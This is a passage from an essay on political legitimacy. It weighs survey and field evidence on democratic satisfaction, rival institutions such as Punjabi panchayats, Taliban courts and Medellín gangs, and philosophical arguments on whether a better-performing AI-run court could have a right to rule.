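Across ten survey sources covering about 650,000 people, countries with faster economic growth had clearly higher average satisfaction with democracy over ten years, after removing the effect of how rich each country was to begin with. Satisfaction also rose and fell with growth over time in Argentina, Brazil, Greece and Spain. It fell steeply in Greece and Spain during the financial crisis and had not fully recovered years after their economies began to recover. A government that loses people's confidence in a slump may therefore have trouble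 regaining it through an ordinary recovery.

However, Fukuyama and his co-authors did not run the test they had asked for. They compared growth with satisfaction, not with backsliding, and they call their evidence purely descriptive. They also describe their data as measuring support for democracy, although people were asked how satisfied they were with it. In their reply, *Beyond Performance*, Carothers and Hartnett (2025) point out that Greece, Italy, Japan and Spain, which Fukuyama and his co-authors list among the least trusting democracies, have not backslid. They add that income per person grew faster in the United States between 2020 and 2024 than in Australia, Canada, New Zealand or Britain, by an average of 1.9% a year, yet only the United States was having serious trouble with its democracy. Four comparison countries are too few to prove much, and voters may judge the economy more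 by the price of groceries than by national income. But the low-trust democracies that have not backslid are hard to reconcile with the view that dissatisfaction leads to backsliding.

Neither side has moved much since. On the Democracy Paradox podcast page *Tom Carothers Says We Misunderstand Democratic Backsliding* (2025), Carothers again describes backsliding as a failure to constrain power. In the ECPS interview *Democratic Backsliding Is Not Universal*, Magaloni maintains that the critics have missed how much delivery matters, though she agrees that citizens have not abandoned democracy.

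El Salvador is the hardest case for Carothers and Hartnett's argument. Nayib Bukele won the presidency in 2019 after years of extreme gang violence, and his approval rating has at times exceeded 90%. Voters re-elected him in 2024 with almost 85% of the vote, after seeing how he governed. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Performance Legitimacy*, a summary from Stanford's centre for research on democracy (CDDRL), notes that many Salvadorans still see him as their best hope of security, despite a long state of emergency and what is now the world's highest imprisonment rate. These voters seem to have accepted weaker rights in exchange for safer streets. Carothers and Hartnett reply that such leaders partly manufacture their popularity. Before Turkey's 2023 election, for example, the state channel gave Erdoğan's campaign 32 hours of coverage and his main challenger 32 minutes.

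Fukuyama and his co-authors are more persuasive on why democracies struggle to deliver. Courts and second chambers can veto a project, and organised opponents can use environmental reviews, public hearings and property rights to delay it. Few ordinary voters attend the hearings, so the people who use these procedures are often those with the most to lose from a new railway or housing estate. Californian voters approved a high-speed rail line in 2008 and are still waiting for it. Australia shows that a democracy can still build. Both of its main parties have backed large public works, and its citizens are among the more satisfied.

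### Satisfaction moves with the economy, support hardly does

In *Effective Government and Evaluations of Democracy*, Claassen and Magalhães (2021) measured satisfaction with democracy separately from support for it. For satisfaction, they used questions about how well democracy works in the respondent's country. For support, they used questions about whether democracy is desirable and whether people would prefer an undemocratic alternative. The data cover 91 countries that were at least somewhat democratic, from 1988 to 2018.

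Denmark and Brazil differ in so many ways that simply comparing them reveals little about the effect of good government. Claassen and Magalhães therefore followed each country over time and examined how opinion changed when its own growth, healthcare or murder rate changed. Economic growth raised satisfaction with democracy, violent crime and perceived corruption lowered it, and the quality of healthcare made no difference. None of these had a direct effect on support for democracy. Violent crime gradually reduced support indirectly, by making people less satisfied with democracy. Claassen and Magalhães found no such indirect effect for economic growth.

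This is fairly strong evidence that people do not give up on democracy because of a recession. It also fits El Salvador, where the failure that mattered was violence, not slow growth. Results may still matter over a longer period. Fukuyama and colleagues cite work by the economist Daron Acemoglu and others, who found that people who had lived under democracy supported it more, but that this effect came almost entirely from those whose democracy had been successful, with growth, stability, public services and low inequality. A person's lifetime of experience changes much more slowly than the growth rate, so both findings could be true. Easton himself expected that a government's persistent failure would eventually turn people against the regime.

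Good results can also make people loyal enough to commit money and time to their country. Fukuyama and colleagues point to research on the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of public works and welfare in the 1930s. People who had benefited from it later bought more war bonds and volunteered more during the Second World War. Buying a bond takes more commitment than answering a survey question. But their country was both democratic and generous to them, and we cannot tell from the research which of the two they were rewarding.

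### What people would want in exchange for elections

People can tell an interviewer they support democracy without giving anything up for it. In *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) tried to find out what people would accept in its place. In late 2021 and early 2022, they surveyed 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States, and showed every participant seven pairs of imaginary societies. The societies differed at random in whether they had free elections, whether they had public health insurance, whether effort or connections helped people get ahead, how unequal incomes were, how rich the country was, and what the participant would earn. Participants chose one society from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10.

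Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one adds to a society's rating and express one in terms of another. In the United States, free elections raised the rating about 2.2 times as much as an extra 100% of average income did. This implies that offsetting the loss of free elections would take about 220% of average income, on top of what a person already earns. The table gives the equivalent amount for each feature, as a percentage of the country's average income.

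| Feature given up | Brazil | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free elections | 168% | 236% | 219% |
| Public health insurance | 65% | 200% | 54% |
| Effort mattering more than connections | 15% | 55% | 40% |
| A more equal society | 2% | 40% | 1% |

Adserà and colleagues estimate that income would have to roughly triple before people preferred a country without free elections. The experiment only showed people personal incomes from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so the tripling comes from extending a straight line far beyond the data. The researchers found that people did not react more strongly to losses than to gains, which makes a straight line more reasonable. Even so, the finding that elections outweighed a moderate rise in income is much better supported than the estimate that it would have to triple.

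About three quarters of participants would prefer a society with free elections to an otherwise identical one without them. Most of the rest were only mildly against democracy, and about 3% were strongly against it. The researchers then simulated what a society without elections would need to offer for a majority to prefer it to a democracy. In France, public health insurance and reward for effort were enough if the democracy had neither. In Brazil it also needed more equality and incomes three times as high, and in the United States incomes about four times as high. These simulations are noisy because they rest on only fourteen ratings per person. They imply, for example, that about 40% of French participants would dislike living in a richer country even if they were richer themselves.

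The experiment compared having free elections with having none at all. Participants who rejected a society without elections may have been thinking of secret police as well as the lost vote. If so, part of the value they placed on elections was for protection against abuse, which Scharpf counted as output. Real leaders usually remove safeguards one at a time, and Adserà and colleagues acknowledge that voters in other experiments tolerate candidates who commit smaller violations. Carothers and Hartnett cite one such study, by Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik, which found that polarised American voters rarely abandon an undemocratic politician whose policies they like. Handing a single task to an AI-run institution would be much more like these smaller steps than like abolishing elections.

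### Choosing who builds an underground line

People's willingness to trade procedure for results looks quite different when the decision is local and technical. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that most people do not want to take part in politics. In their account, people want things to run well and want to know that nobody is cheating them, and they seek a say only when something has gone wrong.

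Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski, in *Why it's not just about the outcome*, tested how far citizens trade procedure for results with 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Participants chose between two hypothetical commissions to plan a new underground line in their region. The commissions' members were elected, were sent by local governments or were independent experts. The commissions also differed in whether their documents and negotiations were public, whether they decided unanimously or by majority, whether local authorities had to approve their decisions, and how far they overran the budget.

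Results mattered most to participants. They were almost 20 percentage points more likely to choose a commission that overspent by 0–10% than one that overspent by 20–30%. But they also preferred elected members to experts or delegates, and open proceedings to closed ones. If Hibbing and Theiss-Morse were right, these preferences should have been stronger for commissions that overspent badly, but they weren't. Participants wanted some control even over commissions that performed well. They cared more about who the members were when the commission could act without anyone else's approval.

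Strebel and colleagues point out that many residents demonstrated against the planned runways at Berlin's new airport, and against the lack of consultation, before anyone knew about the overspending. The project ran years late and far over budget, and most of the public attention came after the scandals, but the early protests mean that the case fits the stealth theory less well than it first seems to.

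An agency that stays within budget serves everyone, but people can also like a decision just because it went their way. Himmelroos and Setälä studied this in an experiment with 1,243 people in Finland, who read about a parliamentary decision on euthanasia. Agreement with the decision had the largest effect on how legitimate participants thought the process was. Involving experts or citizens also made the process seem more legitimate. The effect of agreement complicates output legitimacy as Scharpf defined it, because people who approve of a decision may sincerely believe that it serves the common interest when it mainly serves theirs, and on a moral question such as euthanasia there is no measure like a budget to check that belief against.

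### Officials who treat people fairly

In *Creating Political Legitimacy* (2009), the Swedish political scientist Bo Rothstein argues that scholars overrate elections as a source of legitimacy. He thinks governments win or lose it mainly through how they exercise power, and above all through impartiality. Most people vote every few years but deal with tax officials, teachers, police officers and hospitals regularly. Someone who has to bribe a nurse is unlikely to mind less because the government was fairly elected. Elections also produce losers, who may fear the winners unless they can count on officials to be impartial.

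Rothstein draws on a comparison of 72 countries by the political scientist Bruce Gilley, in which the rule of law, control of corruption and effective administration together predicted legitimacy better than democratic rights did. But countries with honest officials usually have many other advantages that could also explain their legitimacy, a weakness of cross-country comparisons that Claassen and Magalhães tried to avoid. They found that perceived corruption lowers satisfaction with democracy, which supports Rothstein, but only on satisfaction.

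Rothstein places impartiality on the output side, but a tax office that treats rich and poor alike is following a fair procedure, which Schmidt would call throughput. His argument is therefore better understood not as a case for results over procedure, but as a claim that how officials apply the rules matters more than how citizens choose the people who make them.

The psychologist Tom Tyler reached a similar view from studying individuals. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Their belief in the legitimacy of these authorities depended more on whether they thought they had been treated fairly than on whether they had won their case or escaped a fine. They valued the chance to tell their side, even when they did not expect it to change the decision,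 and they wanted officials to be neutral, polite and honest. Those who thought the authorities were legitimate were also more likely to report obeying the law.

The weakness of such interviews is that people who lose tend to decide that the process was unfair. *Reconsidering the role of procedures for decision acceptance* (2016), by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, reports a series of experiments designed to separate the effect of a fair procedure from that of a favorable outcome. The experiments confirmed that people accept decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair. But their view of the procedure depended partly on whether they liked the outcome, and the outcome was by far the strongest influence on acceptance. A government that adds a hearing or publishes its reasons would probably win over some of the people it disappoints, but not most of them.

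### Following a rule because the group chose it

Laboratory experiments can show whether having a say in a rule changes how people behave under it. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had students play a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players earns more by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both are selfish. After several rounds, the students voted on whether to fine anyone who behaved selfishly towards a cooperative partner. Under the fine, a player who expected the other to cooperate did best by cooperating too.

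The computer either counted the students' votes on whether to introduce the fine, or ignored them and decided at random. Students knew which had happened. Under the same fine, they cooperated more when their group had voted for it than when the computer had imposed it.

The difference remained when the researchers compared students who had voted the same way and ended up with the same rule, some by vote and some by the computer's random override. This comparison addresses the objection that groups that vote for a fine contain more cooperative people to begin with.

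One explanation is that people feel bound by a rule they helped to make. Another is that the vote gave them information, since a student who learns that most of the group wanted the fine has reason to expect cooperation. Either way, a rule can work better because the people under it chose it, so an institution that imposes the best rule on paper may lose some of the benefit. Engel found that his participants valued a vote mainly for what it could get them, and here the vote also affected what the students did afterwards. However, the stakes were small, and the students shared an interest in cooperating, which groups divided over religion or land often lack.

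### Why losers accept defeat

An election is most useful as a source of legitimacy when it persuades the losing side to obey the winner. Political scientists call this losers' consent, after a 2005 book of that name by Christopher Anderson and four colleagues. People who voted for the losing side are usually less satisfied with how democracy works than people who voted for the winner, but in most democracies they still pay their taxes, obey the new government's laws and start preparing for the next election.

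Losers accept defeat partly because their party can win the next election in four years, so they have more to gain from keeping the system than from fighting it. They also care about how much they have lost. Anderson and Christine Guillory found in 1997 that the gap in satisfaction between winners and losers in European democracies was smaller where several parties shared power than where the winner governed alone. The shopkeeper who opposed the street closure has both reasons to accept it if her party may win the next council election and already has a seat on the transport committee.

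Citizens can withhold consent even when the procedure is sound. Carothers and Hartnett describe survey research from before the 2020 American presidential election that found many of Trump's supporters wanted him to resist a defeat. Their most common justification was that they supported Trump and disliked his opponent, Joe Biden, rather than any concern about fraud. For voters who reasoned this way, the election was legitimate only if Trump won, which is an extreme version of judging a procedure by its outcome.

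Rulers who base their claim to authority on results have to give losers some other reason to comply. They can say that the policy will benefit everyone in the long run, or that people who lose on one decision will gain on others. That may satisfy someone with a noisier street and a better hospital, but probably not someone who keeps losing or who disagrees about what counts as a good result. Without elections, such people have no set date on which they can hope to replace their rulers.

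### Rule by experts and strong leaders

Many people are open to rule by experts. In Pew's 2023 survey, 58% of people in the median country thought it would be good if experts, rather than elected officials, made decisions according to what they considered best for the country. The median was 26% for a strong leader who could act without interference from parliament or the courts, and 15% for military rule. This suggests that most people who favor rule by experts don't want a dictator.

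The 58% figure for expert rule is hard to reconcile with the claim by Adserà and colleagues that, in almost all the countries covered by major surveys, over 90% of people prefer democracy to alternatives such as military rule or technocratic management. Part of the explanation is that Pew asked about each system separately. In a country where 77% approved of representative democracy and 58% approved of expert rule, at least 35% would have to approve of both. Many of them may be picturing experts working within a democracy, such as at an independent central bank, rather than replacing it.

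Pew's question also leaves out who would appoint the experts and who could dismiss them. When Strebel and colleagues made people choose, participants preferred elected members even for something as technical as an underground line, especially when nobody could overrule the commission. Support for expert rule would therefore probably fall if respondents were told that the experts' decisions would be final.

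## When people turn from the state to a rival institution

Most people who tell a pollster that experts should govern have never lived under an institution that competes with their elected government. In many poorer countries, people do live with such rivals. Someone whose neighbour has moved a boundary stone can go to a state court, village elders, a cleric or the local armed group. If one of these starts to work better, people will presumably use it more, but it is less obvious that they will think worse of the others. They can also come to rely on it without changing their allegiance, since a person may take a dispute to the quickest judge and still feel bound only by the state.

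### Good news about the courts in rural Punjab

The most direct test comes from Punjab, Pakistan. In *Trust in State and Nonstate Actors*, Acemoglu, Cheema and colleagues (2020) asked whether good news about state courts would change villagers' opinion of the panchayat, a council of elders and other influential locals that settles disputes outside the state's legal system.

Villagers had good reasons to avoid the courts, where a case took two or three years on average. They estimated that a theft case costing 1,000 rupees to settle before a panchayat would cost about 23,000 in court. A panchayat meets in the village and decides quickly, and the community enforces its rulings through boycotts and ostracism. But it also ignores state law and gives little voice to women and the poor. Pakistan's Supreme Court has ruled against panchayats that ordered girls into marriage as punishment for crimes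 committed by their male relatives. Villagers rated their likelihood of using state courts at about 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and panchayats at about 6.5.

The researchers surveyed 2,986 men in 37 villages in 2015 and another 872 in 2019. They surveyed only men because women in the pilot interviews had less direct experience of either forum. Each man played two games, in which he could earn up to one and a half times the average daily income.

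In the first game, he divided 250 rupees between himself and a fund to help people in his community take disputes to state courts. He then received a separate 250 rupees and made the same choice about a fund for panchayats, so giving more to one fund did not leave less for the other. In the second game, he could invest part of 250 rupees in a plaintiff's case. If he invested X, he would take home 250 − X + hX, where h measured how effective the forum was, from 0 (useless) to 2 (fully effective). A man who thought that panchayats got plaintiffs what they were owed should have invested more in a panchayat case. The researchers had no reliable local figures for h and set it to 1 for both forums, so everyone took home 250 rupees, but the players did not know this when they chose.

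After the first round, the surveyor told each man some true news. A new policy in Multan, a nearby district, had resolved 6,000 cases in two months and cut the backlog by 20%. The courts in his own district had now adopted the policy and could resolve most of their pending cases within a year. Almost none of the men had heard this before, and the news did not mention panchayats. The men then played both games again, giving about 15% more to the fund for state courts and about 10% less to the fund for panchayats.

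### Politeness and contrast

A man who has just heard a surveyor praise the courts may favour them out of politeness. To measure this, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group no news about the courts. The surveyor told this group only that he liked the state system but did not know how well it was working. The last column of the table shows the change that remains after allowing for this group's response.

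| Measure | Before the news | Change after the news | Change beyond the opinion-only group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected use of state courts (0–10) | 4.06 | +0.80 | +0.69 |
| Rupees given to the state-court fund | 104.8 | +15.4 | +12.5 |
| Rupees invested in a state-court case | 115.4 | +14.6 | +16.1 |
| Expected use of panchayats (0–10) | 6.64 | −0.55 | −0.38 |
| Rupees given to the panchayat fund | 104.0 | −10.4 | −4.8 |
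| Rupees invested in a panchayat case | 116.7 | −12.1 | −6.8 |

The gains for state courts hold up well, but the estimated losses for panchayats shrink by roughly half, and the remaining loss to their fund is only marginally significant. In their supplement, Acemoglu and colleagues also compare the two groups directly, adjusting for how much each man gave at the start, and find losses of 4.4 and 5.8 rupees. The spillover onto panchayats therefore seems to be real, but closer to 5% than the 10% the researchers emphasise.

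In 2019 they also ran a version of the fund game in which 249 men sealed their choices in envelopes that nobody could trace to them. The men gave 34 rupees more to state courts and 21 rupees less to panchayats. Effects were larger in all the 2019 games, perhaps because an unusually active Supreme Court had made good news about the courts easier to believe. However, this round had no opinion-only group, and the men may still have wanted to do what seemed expected of them, even though their choices were anonymous.

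Panchayats may also have suffered only because they looked worse beside an improved court. In speed-dating studies, for example, people rate a date lower if the previous one was very attractive. The researchers checked for such contrast effects by having 250 men play the same games with local sports clubs in place of panchayats. If contrast were the cause, the clubs should have lost money too. Instead the clubs, which don't compete with the courts, gained slightly, by 3.6 rupees in the fund game and 5.2 in the investment game. A few villagers in focus groups explained that clubs would do better if the state ran its sports boards better.

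### How using an institution changes what people believe about it

Acemoglu and colleagues use motivated reasoning, the tendency to choose beliefs partly because they are comfortable, to explain why faster courts make a panchayat look worse. In their example, a coal miner who cannot easily change jobs persuades himself that mining is safe. A villager who depends on the panchayat similarly has a motive to think well of it. Once he expects to use the courts, that motive weakens and his opinion of the panchayat drops, which makes him less likely to go back to it. The reverse can also happen, when bad courts drive people to panchayats and the habit of using panchayats makes the courts look even worse.

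The men's stated beliefs changed as this theory predicts. On ten-point scales, trust in panchayats fell by 0.24 and their perceived effectiveness by 0.17, while trust in state courts rose by 0.87. But after hearing one encouraging report, the men still trusted panchayats more than courts (about 6.3 versus 5.7) and still expected to use them more.

The fall in trust might also be rational. Some villagers may have already believed that panchayats work badly wherever courts work well, though nobody in the researchers' focus groups said so, and the responses of men with different starting beliefs didn't fit this explanation. Or they may have reasoned that a panchayat relies on neighbours to enforce its rulings, so it becomes weaker if the neighbours start going to court. The men did predict that others would move towards the courts, but telling some of them that others in the village had heard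 the same news made no difference, which counts somewhat against the second explanation.

One result fits the theory less well. In 2019, some men read the news attributed to national television, which villagers tend to trust, and others read the same news attributed to private channels. The more credible source produced a larger shift towards state courts but no clearly larger shift away from panchayats. With only 373 men, this part of the study may have been too small to detect one.

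The experiment measured opinions minutes after people heard the news, so we don't know whether those opinions lasted. A villager who later waited three years for a verdict would presumably change his mind again. The researchers also didn't track where people took real disputes, although they said they were starting a study that would.

It is also doubtful that the games measured allegiance. The abstract of the working-paper version, Acemoglu, Cheema and colleagues' *Trust in State and Non-State Actors* (2018), reports "a decreased allegiance to the non-state actor". This phrase rests on questions about how important it was to build a relationship with each forum and how much effort the respondent would put into doing so. After the good news, the men planned to put less effort into their relationship with state courts as well, presumably because people need fewer personal connections in a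 court that works. The questions therefore come closer to measuring patronage than readiness to obey. Nobody in the experiment had to accept a ruling that went against him. A man could sensibly invest in a plaintiff's case because he expected a quick verdict, and still defy the court if he were the defendant.

### Taliban courts

Afghans faced a similar choice between judges before 2021, while the Taliban were fighting the government. Early in Ashraf Ghani's presidency, only 25% expressed confidence in the judicial system, according to a Gallup poll cited in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Taliban justice system appeals to Afghans*. The Taliban set up mobile courts that reached villages outside the areas they controlled. Newsweek Pakistan's *The Ruling Class* describes a man named Khan who feared a shootout over a land feud and, with the other family's agreement, took it to a Taliban court.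 He called these courts "easier, more transparent, quick". The article adds that the Taliban themselves may not have been popular, which suggests that many people relied on the courts without feeling much allegiance to the movement.

The Taliban courts offered more than speed. Khan also said that a corrupt Taliban judge would be beheaded. Fear is hard to separate from good service in a court, because a ruling is of little use unless the loser complies. Western governments spent millions promoting customary councils as an alternative to the failing state courts. Afghan Eye's *How the Taliban Won?* (2023), a review of a book by the political scientist Adam Baczko, reports that there were so many councils that anyone who disliked one decision could try another. An armed movement could make its rulings final, which made its courts more useful to the winner. But it also means that the loser's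 compliance doesn't show whether he thought the court legitimate. *Rebel rule of law*, a research paper based on dozens of interviews, finds that the courts helped the Taliban consolidate territory and compel civilians to follow their rules. It also describes how the Taliban used the courts to displace both state justice and customary dispute resolution.

The Taliban's judges also had religious standing, and a secular court that was just as quick might have won fewer people over. SSRC's *How the Taliban Justice System Contributed to their Victory in Afghanistan* explains that after the wars of the 1980s, religious scholars held a monopoly on the legitimate exercise of law, and the Taliban were a movement of clerics. An Afghan lawyer quoted in The National's *Afghans flock to Taliban courts seeking swift justice* contrasts the Taliban courts' documented proceedings, often run by mullahs, with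 the informal and largely verbal justice of tribal elders.

The best evidence that the courts changed political loyalties is *Courting Civilians During Conflict*, in which Grasse, Sexton and Wright compared districts over time as the Taliban introduced judges. Where the courts arrived, support for the government fell, support for the Taliban rose, and the Taliban carried out more attacks. The researchers distinguish three possible reasons: people may come to see the rebels as legitimate, they may acquire a stake in rebel rule, or the rebels may get better at coercing them. Someone who won a field in a Taliban court, for example, has such a stake, because a returning government could take the field away. The courts did settle serious disputes, but intimidation of civilians also increased, so the change in opinion can't be attributed to good service alone.

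A rival may not need much allegiance to win. The Diplomat's *Providing Rural Justice Aided Taliban's Takeover of Afghanistan* (2024) cites survey experiments from late 2020 in which more than 60% of Afghans supported peace and were indifferent to the Taliban being in control. Indifference is much weaker than believing that the Taliban had a right to rule, but it left the government with few people willing to defend it when foreign troops withdrew.

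### Donors who pay for the state's work

If people had a fixed amount of loyalty to give, foreign aid should weaken the governments that receive it. In many African countries, foreign donors and charities pay for clinics, wells and schools, and often put their logos on them. A citizen who sees this might conclude that her own government is useless.

Researchers have mostly failed to find this effect. In *Can Donors and Non-State Actors Undermine Citizens' Legitimating Beliefs?* (2012), Audrey Sacks used surveys from across Africa and found that services from donors and other non-state bodies seemed to strengthen citizens' relationship with the state. In *Foreign Aid and State Legitimacy* (2021), Robert Blair and Philip Roessler studied American and Chinese aid, combining surveys, survey experiments and behavioural games in Liberia with data from six African countries. They paid particular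 attention to people's willingness to pay tax, which is a closer measure of allegiance than answers to a general question about trust. They expected some aid to damage the state's legitimacy but found little sign of this and some signs of the opposite.

One plausible reason is that citizens credit their government with attracting the money. Another is that a donor who builds a clinic doesn't claim the right to tax or judge anyone, so accepting its help doesn't require people to choose between the donor and the state.

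### Gangs and the state in Medellín

Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, has a capable administration, but nearly every low- and middle-income neighbourhood also has a gang, known as a combo. The city's roughly 350 combos live mainly from selling drugs, but many also stop fights, punish theft and collect debts, often in return for something like a tax, a weekly fee of a dollar or two. *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2019 survey of nearly 7,000 residents and businesses. In 31% of neighbourhoods, people said that the combo responded to disputes and disorder more often than the state did. Residents trusted the state more on average, yet only 46% agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without the combo.

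Blattman and his co-authors found that such gangs governed more where the state was closer. The usual explanation, that gangs fill a gap left by the state, implies the opposite. The study compared pairs of neighbouring blocks on either side of internal city borders redrawn in 1987, which left some blocks farther from the police station and dispute-resolution offices that served them. Over the next three decades the city nearly tripled its police officers per resident and greatly increased other security spending, so blocks closer to these offices were better placed to benefit. Being 400 metres closer raised gang governance by about 24%. It also raised state services by about 11%, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

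Gang leaders explained that they kept order partly to give the police no reason to come, because police visits scare off drug buyers and lead to arrests. They therefore had more reason to keep the street quiet when the police were closer. The survey results fit this account, since gangs responded most strongly in locations where they could expect high drug profits.

The leaders also believed that good governance made residents loyal, but the evidence contradicts this. Neighbourhoods where combos governed more did rate them as more legitimate, but in the comparison across the 1987 borders, governing more did not make combos more legitimate on average. Near profitable drug markets, both the combo and the state lost legitimacy on the blocks closer to the state, even though the combo was doing more there. Residents seem to have resented the drug trade more than they valued the order. A simple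 correlation between services and legitimacy would have been misleading here, which is a good reason to be cautious about similar correlations elsewhere.

*State-Building in the City* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the same team also helped the city run between April 2018 and December 2019. The team chose 80 small areas, and for 20 months the city greatly increased the presence of civilian officials in 40 of them. Each of the 40 got its own full-time liaison officer, whereas one officer normally covers about 540 blocks. The city also held street festivals and meetings with officials there, and set up a task force to deal with complaints. On average, this did not increase the state's legitimacy or reduce that of the gangs.

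Many residents had barely noticed the programme. Where the state had started out weak, liaison officers reported twice as often as elsewhere that the city had failed to deliver services it had promised. One officer gathered more than 60 people for a meeting, but nobody from the city came. Where the state had started out stronger, residents did notice, the state's legitimacy rose by roughly 10%, and emergency calls about disorder fell by 45%. These estimates come from splitting a small sample in half, so they are less certain than the overall result. If approval of one institution always came at the expense of its rival, the combos' legitimacy should have fallen in these areas, but neither it nor the security they provided measurably fell.

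Blattman and colleagues note other studies in which traditional or non-state authority complements the state. In one, Peter van der Windt and colleagues used rainfall and outbreaks of conflict to study how villagers' opinions of their chiefs affected their support for the government in the Democratic Republic of Congo. When people thought better of the chief, they seemed to support the government more.

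### When one institution's gain is another's loss

Part of the difference between Punjab and Medellín comes from the kind of service involved. A land dispute needs one final ruling, so a villager who takes it to court has little use for the panchayat. A street can have both a police patrol and a gang lookout, and people in Medellín wanted more order than the two provided together. On a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), residents rated how often the state responded to common problems at about 0.4 and how often the combos did at about 0.3. With so much unmet demand, either could do more without reducing the other's role.

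The rival's response matters as well. Panchayats had no chance to respond to a surveyor's good news about the courts, whereas the combos had decades to adapt to the police. Blattman and colleagues describe the gang's choice with a short formula. If a gang earns money only by selling protection, each extra unit of state services changes the amount it supplies by −γ/2β. Here γ measures how easily residents can substitute one provider's services for the other's, and β how fast the price falls as the gang supplies more. Both are positive, so the gang retreats. Once it also has drug income to protect, the response becomes:

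(λπ − γ) / (2β − δπ)

The new term π is the drug income at stake, and λ is how much more the gang gains from governing when the state comes closer. The last term, δ, is negative if each extra bit of governing protects less income than the one before, which keeps the denominator positive. The gang governs more when λπ is larger than γ, that is, when the income it protects outweighs the customers it loses. In rich districts the state is already so dominant that governing would protect little drug income, and gangs rarely try. The formula explains why a better state can face a more active rival, but it covers only what a gang supplies and not what residents believe.

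People also have to be free to leave an institution for its survival to be good evidence that they accept its authority. A Punjabi villager can take his next dispute elsewhere, but in Medellín about half of respondents said that refusing to pay the combo's fee would bring threats or assault. People in that position can go on obeying an institution after losing all respect for it.

Finally, the effect on the state depends heavily on whether the newcomer claims to replace it. A donor's clinic can improve a government's reputation because the government invited the donor in and may be able to take over the clinic later. Taliban judges denied that the government had any right to judge, so each family that brought them a dispute helped establish a competing legal system, whether or not the family wanted the Taliban to rule.

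## Whether better results give a right to rule

An Afghan family that took a land feud to a Taliban judge could expect a quick and final ruling, but that didn't give the judge a right to bind the family that lost. Whether someone has such a right is a question of normative legitimacy, and philosophers have disagreed about it since Plato, who argued that the people with the most knowledge should rule. If knowledge gives a right to rule, an AI-run institution that made better decisions than any person would have a stronger claim than Plato's philosophers.

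### Two courts that always agree

Suppose the shopkeeper could have taken her challenge to the street closure to either of two courts. Human judges run one. The elected government appointed them under a public law, they sign their judgments, a higher court can overrule them, and a judge who takes bribes can lose her post. An AI system runs the other. A company built it to show what its software could do, people began to bring it their disputes, and the local bailiffs got into the habit of enforcing its rulings. No parliament, minister or referendum gave it the job. The two courts have heard the same 1,000 cases and reached the same result every time, and both ruled against the shopkeeper.

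If results alone confer a right to rule, she has equal reason to obey either court. Anyone who disagrees has to point to something besides the rulings. The AI court's judge is not a person, and nobody authorised the court, but people who object to rule by AI often don't make clear which of these is the problem. A court can have one of these features without the other. A Punjabi panchayat has human judges but no authority from the state, and a parliament could set up an AI court by law.

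### The argument from better decisions

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asked what could justify subjecting one's will to that of another. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority is legitimate if it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, finds three clear conditions in Raz's theory, which supply premises 2 to 4 of the argument for rule by AI:

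1. People have reasons to act in certain ways, whatever any authority orders. A driver has reason not to endanger children even where there is no speed limit.
2. An authority is legitimate over a person, on a given matter, if she would follow those reasons better by obeying it than by acting on her own judgement. Raz called this the normal justification thesis.
3. The matter must be one where following the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself (the independence condition).
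4. The authority must reach its directives by trying to weigh the reasons that already apply to the people it binds (the dependence condition).
5. An AI-run institution meets these conditions for nearly everyone, on the matters it decides.
6. It therefore has a right to bind nearly everyone on those matters.

Raz regarded these reasons as facts, so people can be wrong about them. He also thought that a legitimate directive gives people both a reason to comply and a reason not to act on their own view of the matter. If the court has authority, the shopkeeper should not weigh its ruling against her lost sales, because the court has already taken them into account.

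The argument has some intuitive force. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, imagines a passenger having a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board cannot perform the resuscitation himself but can tell another passenger how to do it. That passenger ought to follow the doctor's instructions because the doctor gave them, even though nobody on the plane elected him.

Consent plays only a small part in Raz's theory. In Kirby's account, it can legitimise a regime that would otherwise fall just short, but not one that serves people badly. It therefore matters little for Raz that nobody authorised the AI court. Critics have objected that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, and Raz considered whether consent or a sense of belonging to the community could provide one.

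In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz also accepted that a government's authority varies from person to person. An expert pharmacologist may not be bound by its rules on drug safety, because he would do better relying on his own knowledge. Every human government's authority has gaps of this kind. An institution that outperformed everyone on everything would have far fewer, so the theory could give an AI system wider authority than any state has had.

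The normal justification thesis compares an authority with the person's own judgement, not with rival authorities. Both courts probably pass this test, since people tend to be poor judges of their own disputes. But the two courts could not both have the final word if they disagreed, and Raz held that governments usually need actual power before they can do their main job of coordinating people. This favours whichever court people already obey. If enough people shifted their obedience to the AI court, that would help to make it legitimate.

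### Testing the premises

Someone might reject premise 1 and deny that political questions have right answers. Viehoff points out that this makes it hard to explain why we criticise politicians or prefer one candidate to another. Denying that there are right answers is even less plausible for courts, which often have to establish facts, such as whether a van was in a street on a certain day.

The denial is more plausible when the question is what a community wants. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, study software that summarises the opinions of large groups. They argue that no collective will exists apart from the procedures for finding it, so the summaries can guide a debate but should not be binding. They recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer interviews one citizen and then decides who will govern. Even if the computer always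 named the candidate who would have won an election, voters would have lost the campaign in which they might have changed their minds. This is a good reason not to let an AI system decide whether a town should prefer quiet streets or busy shops. It is a weaker reason not to let one decide whether the council followed the law when it closed a street.

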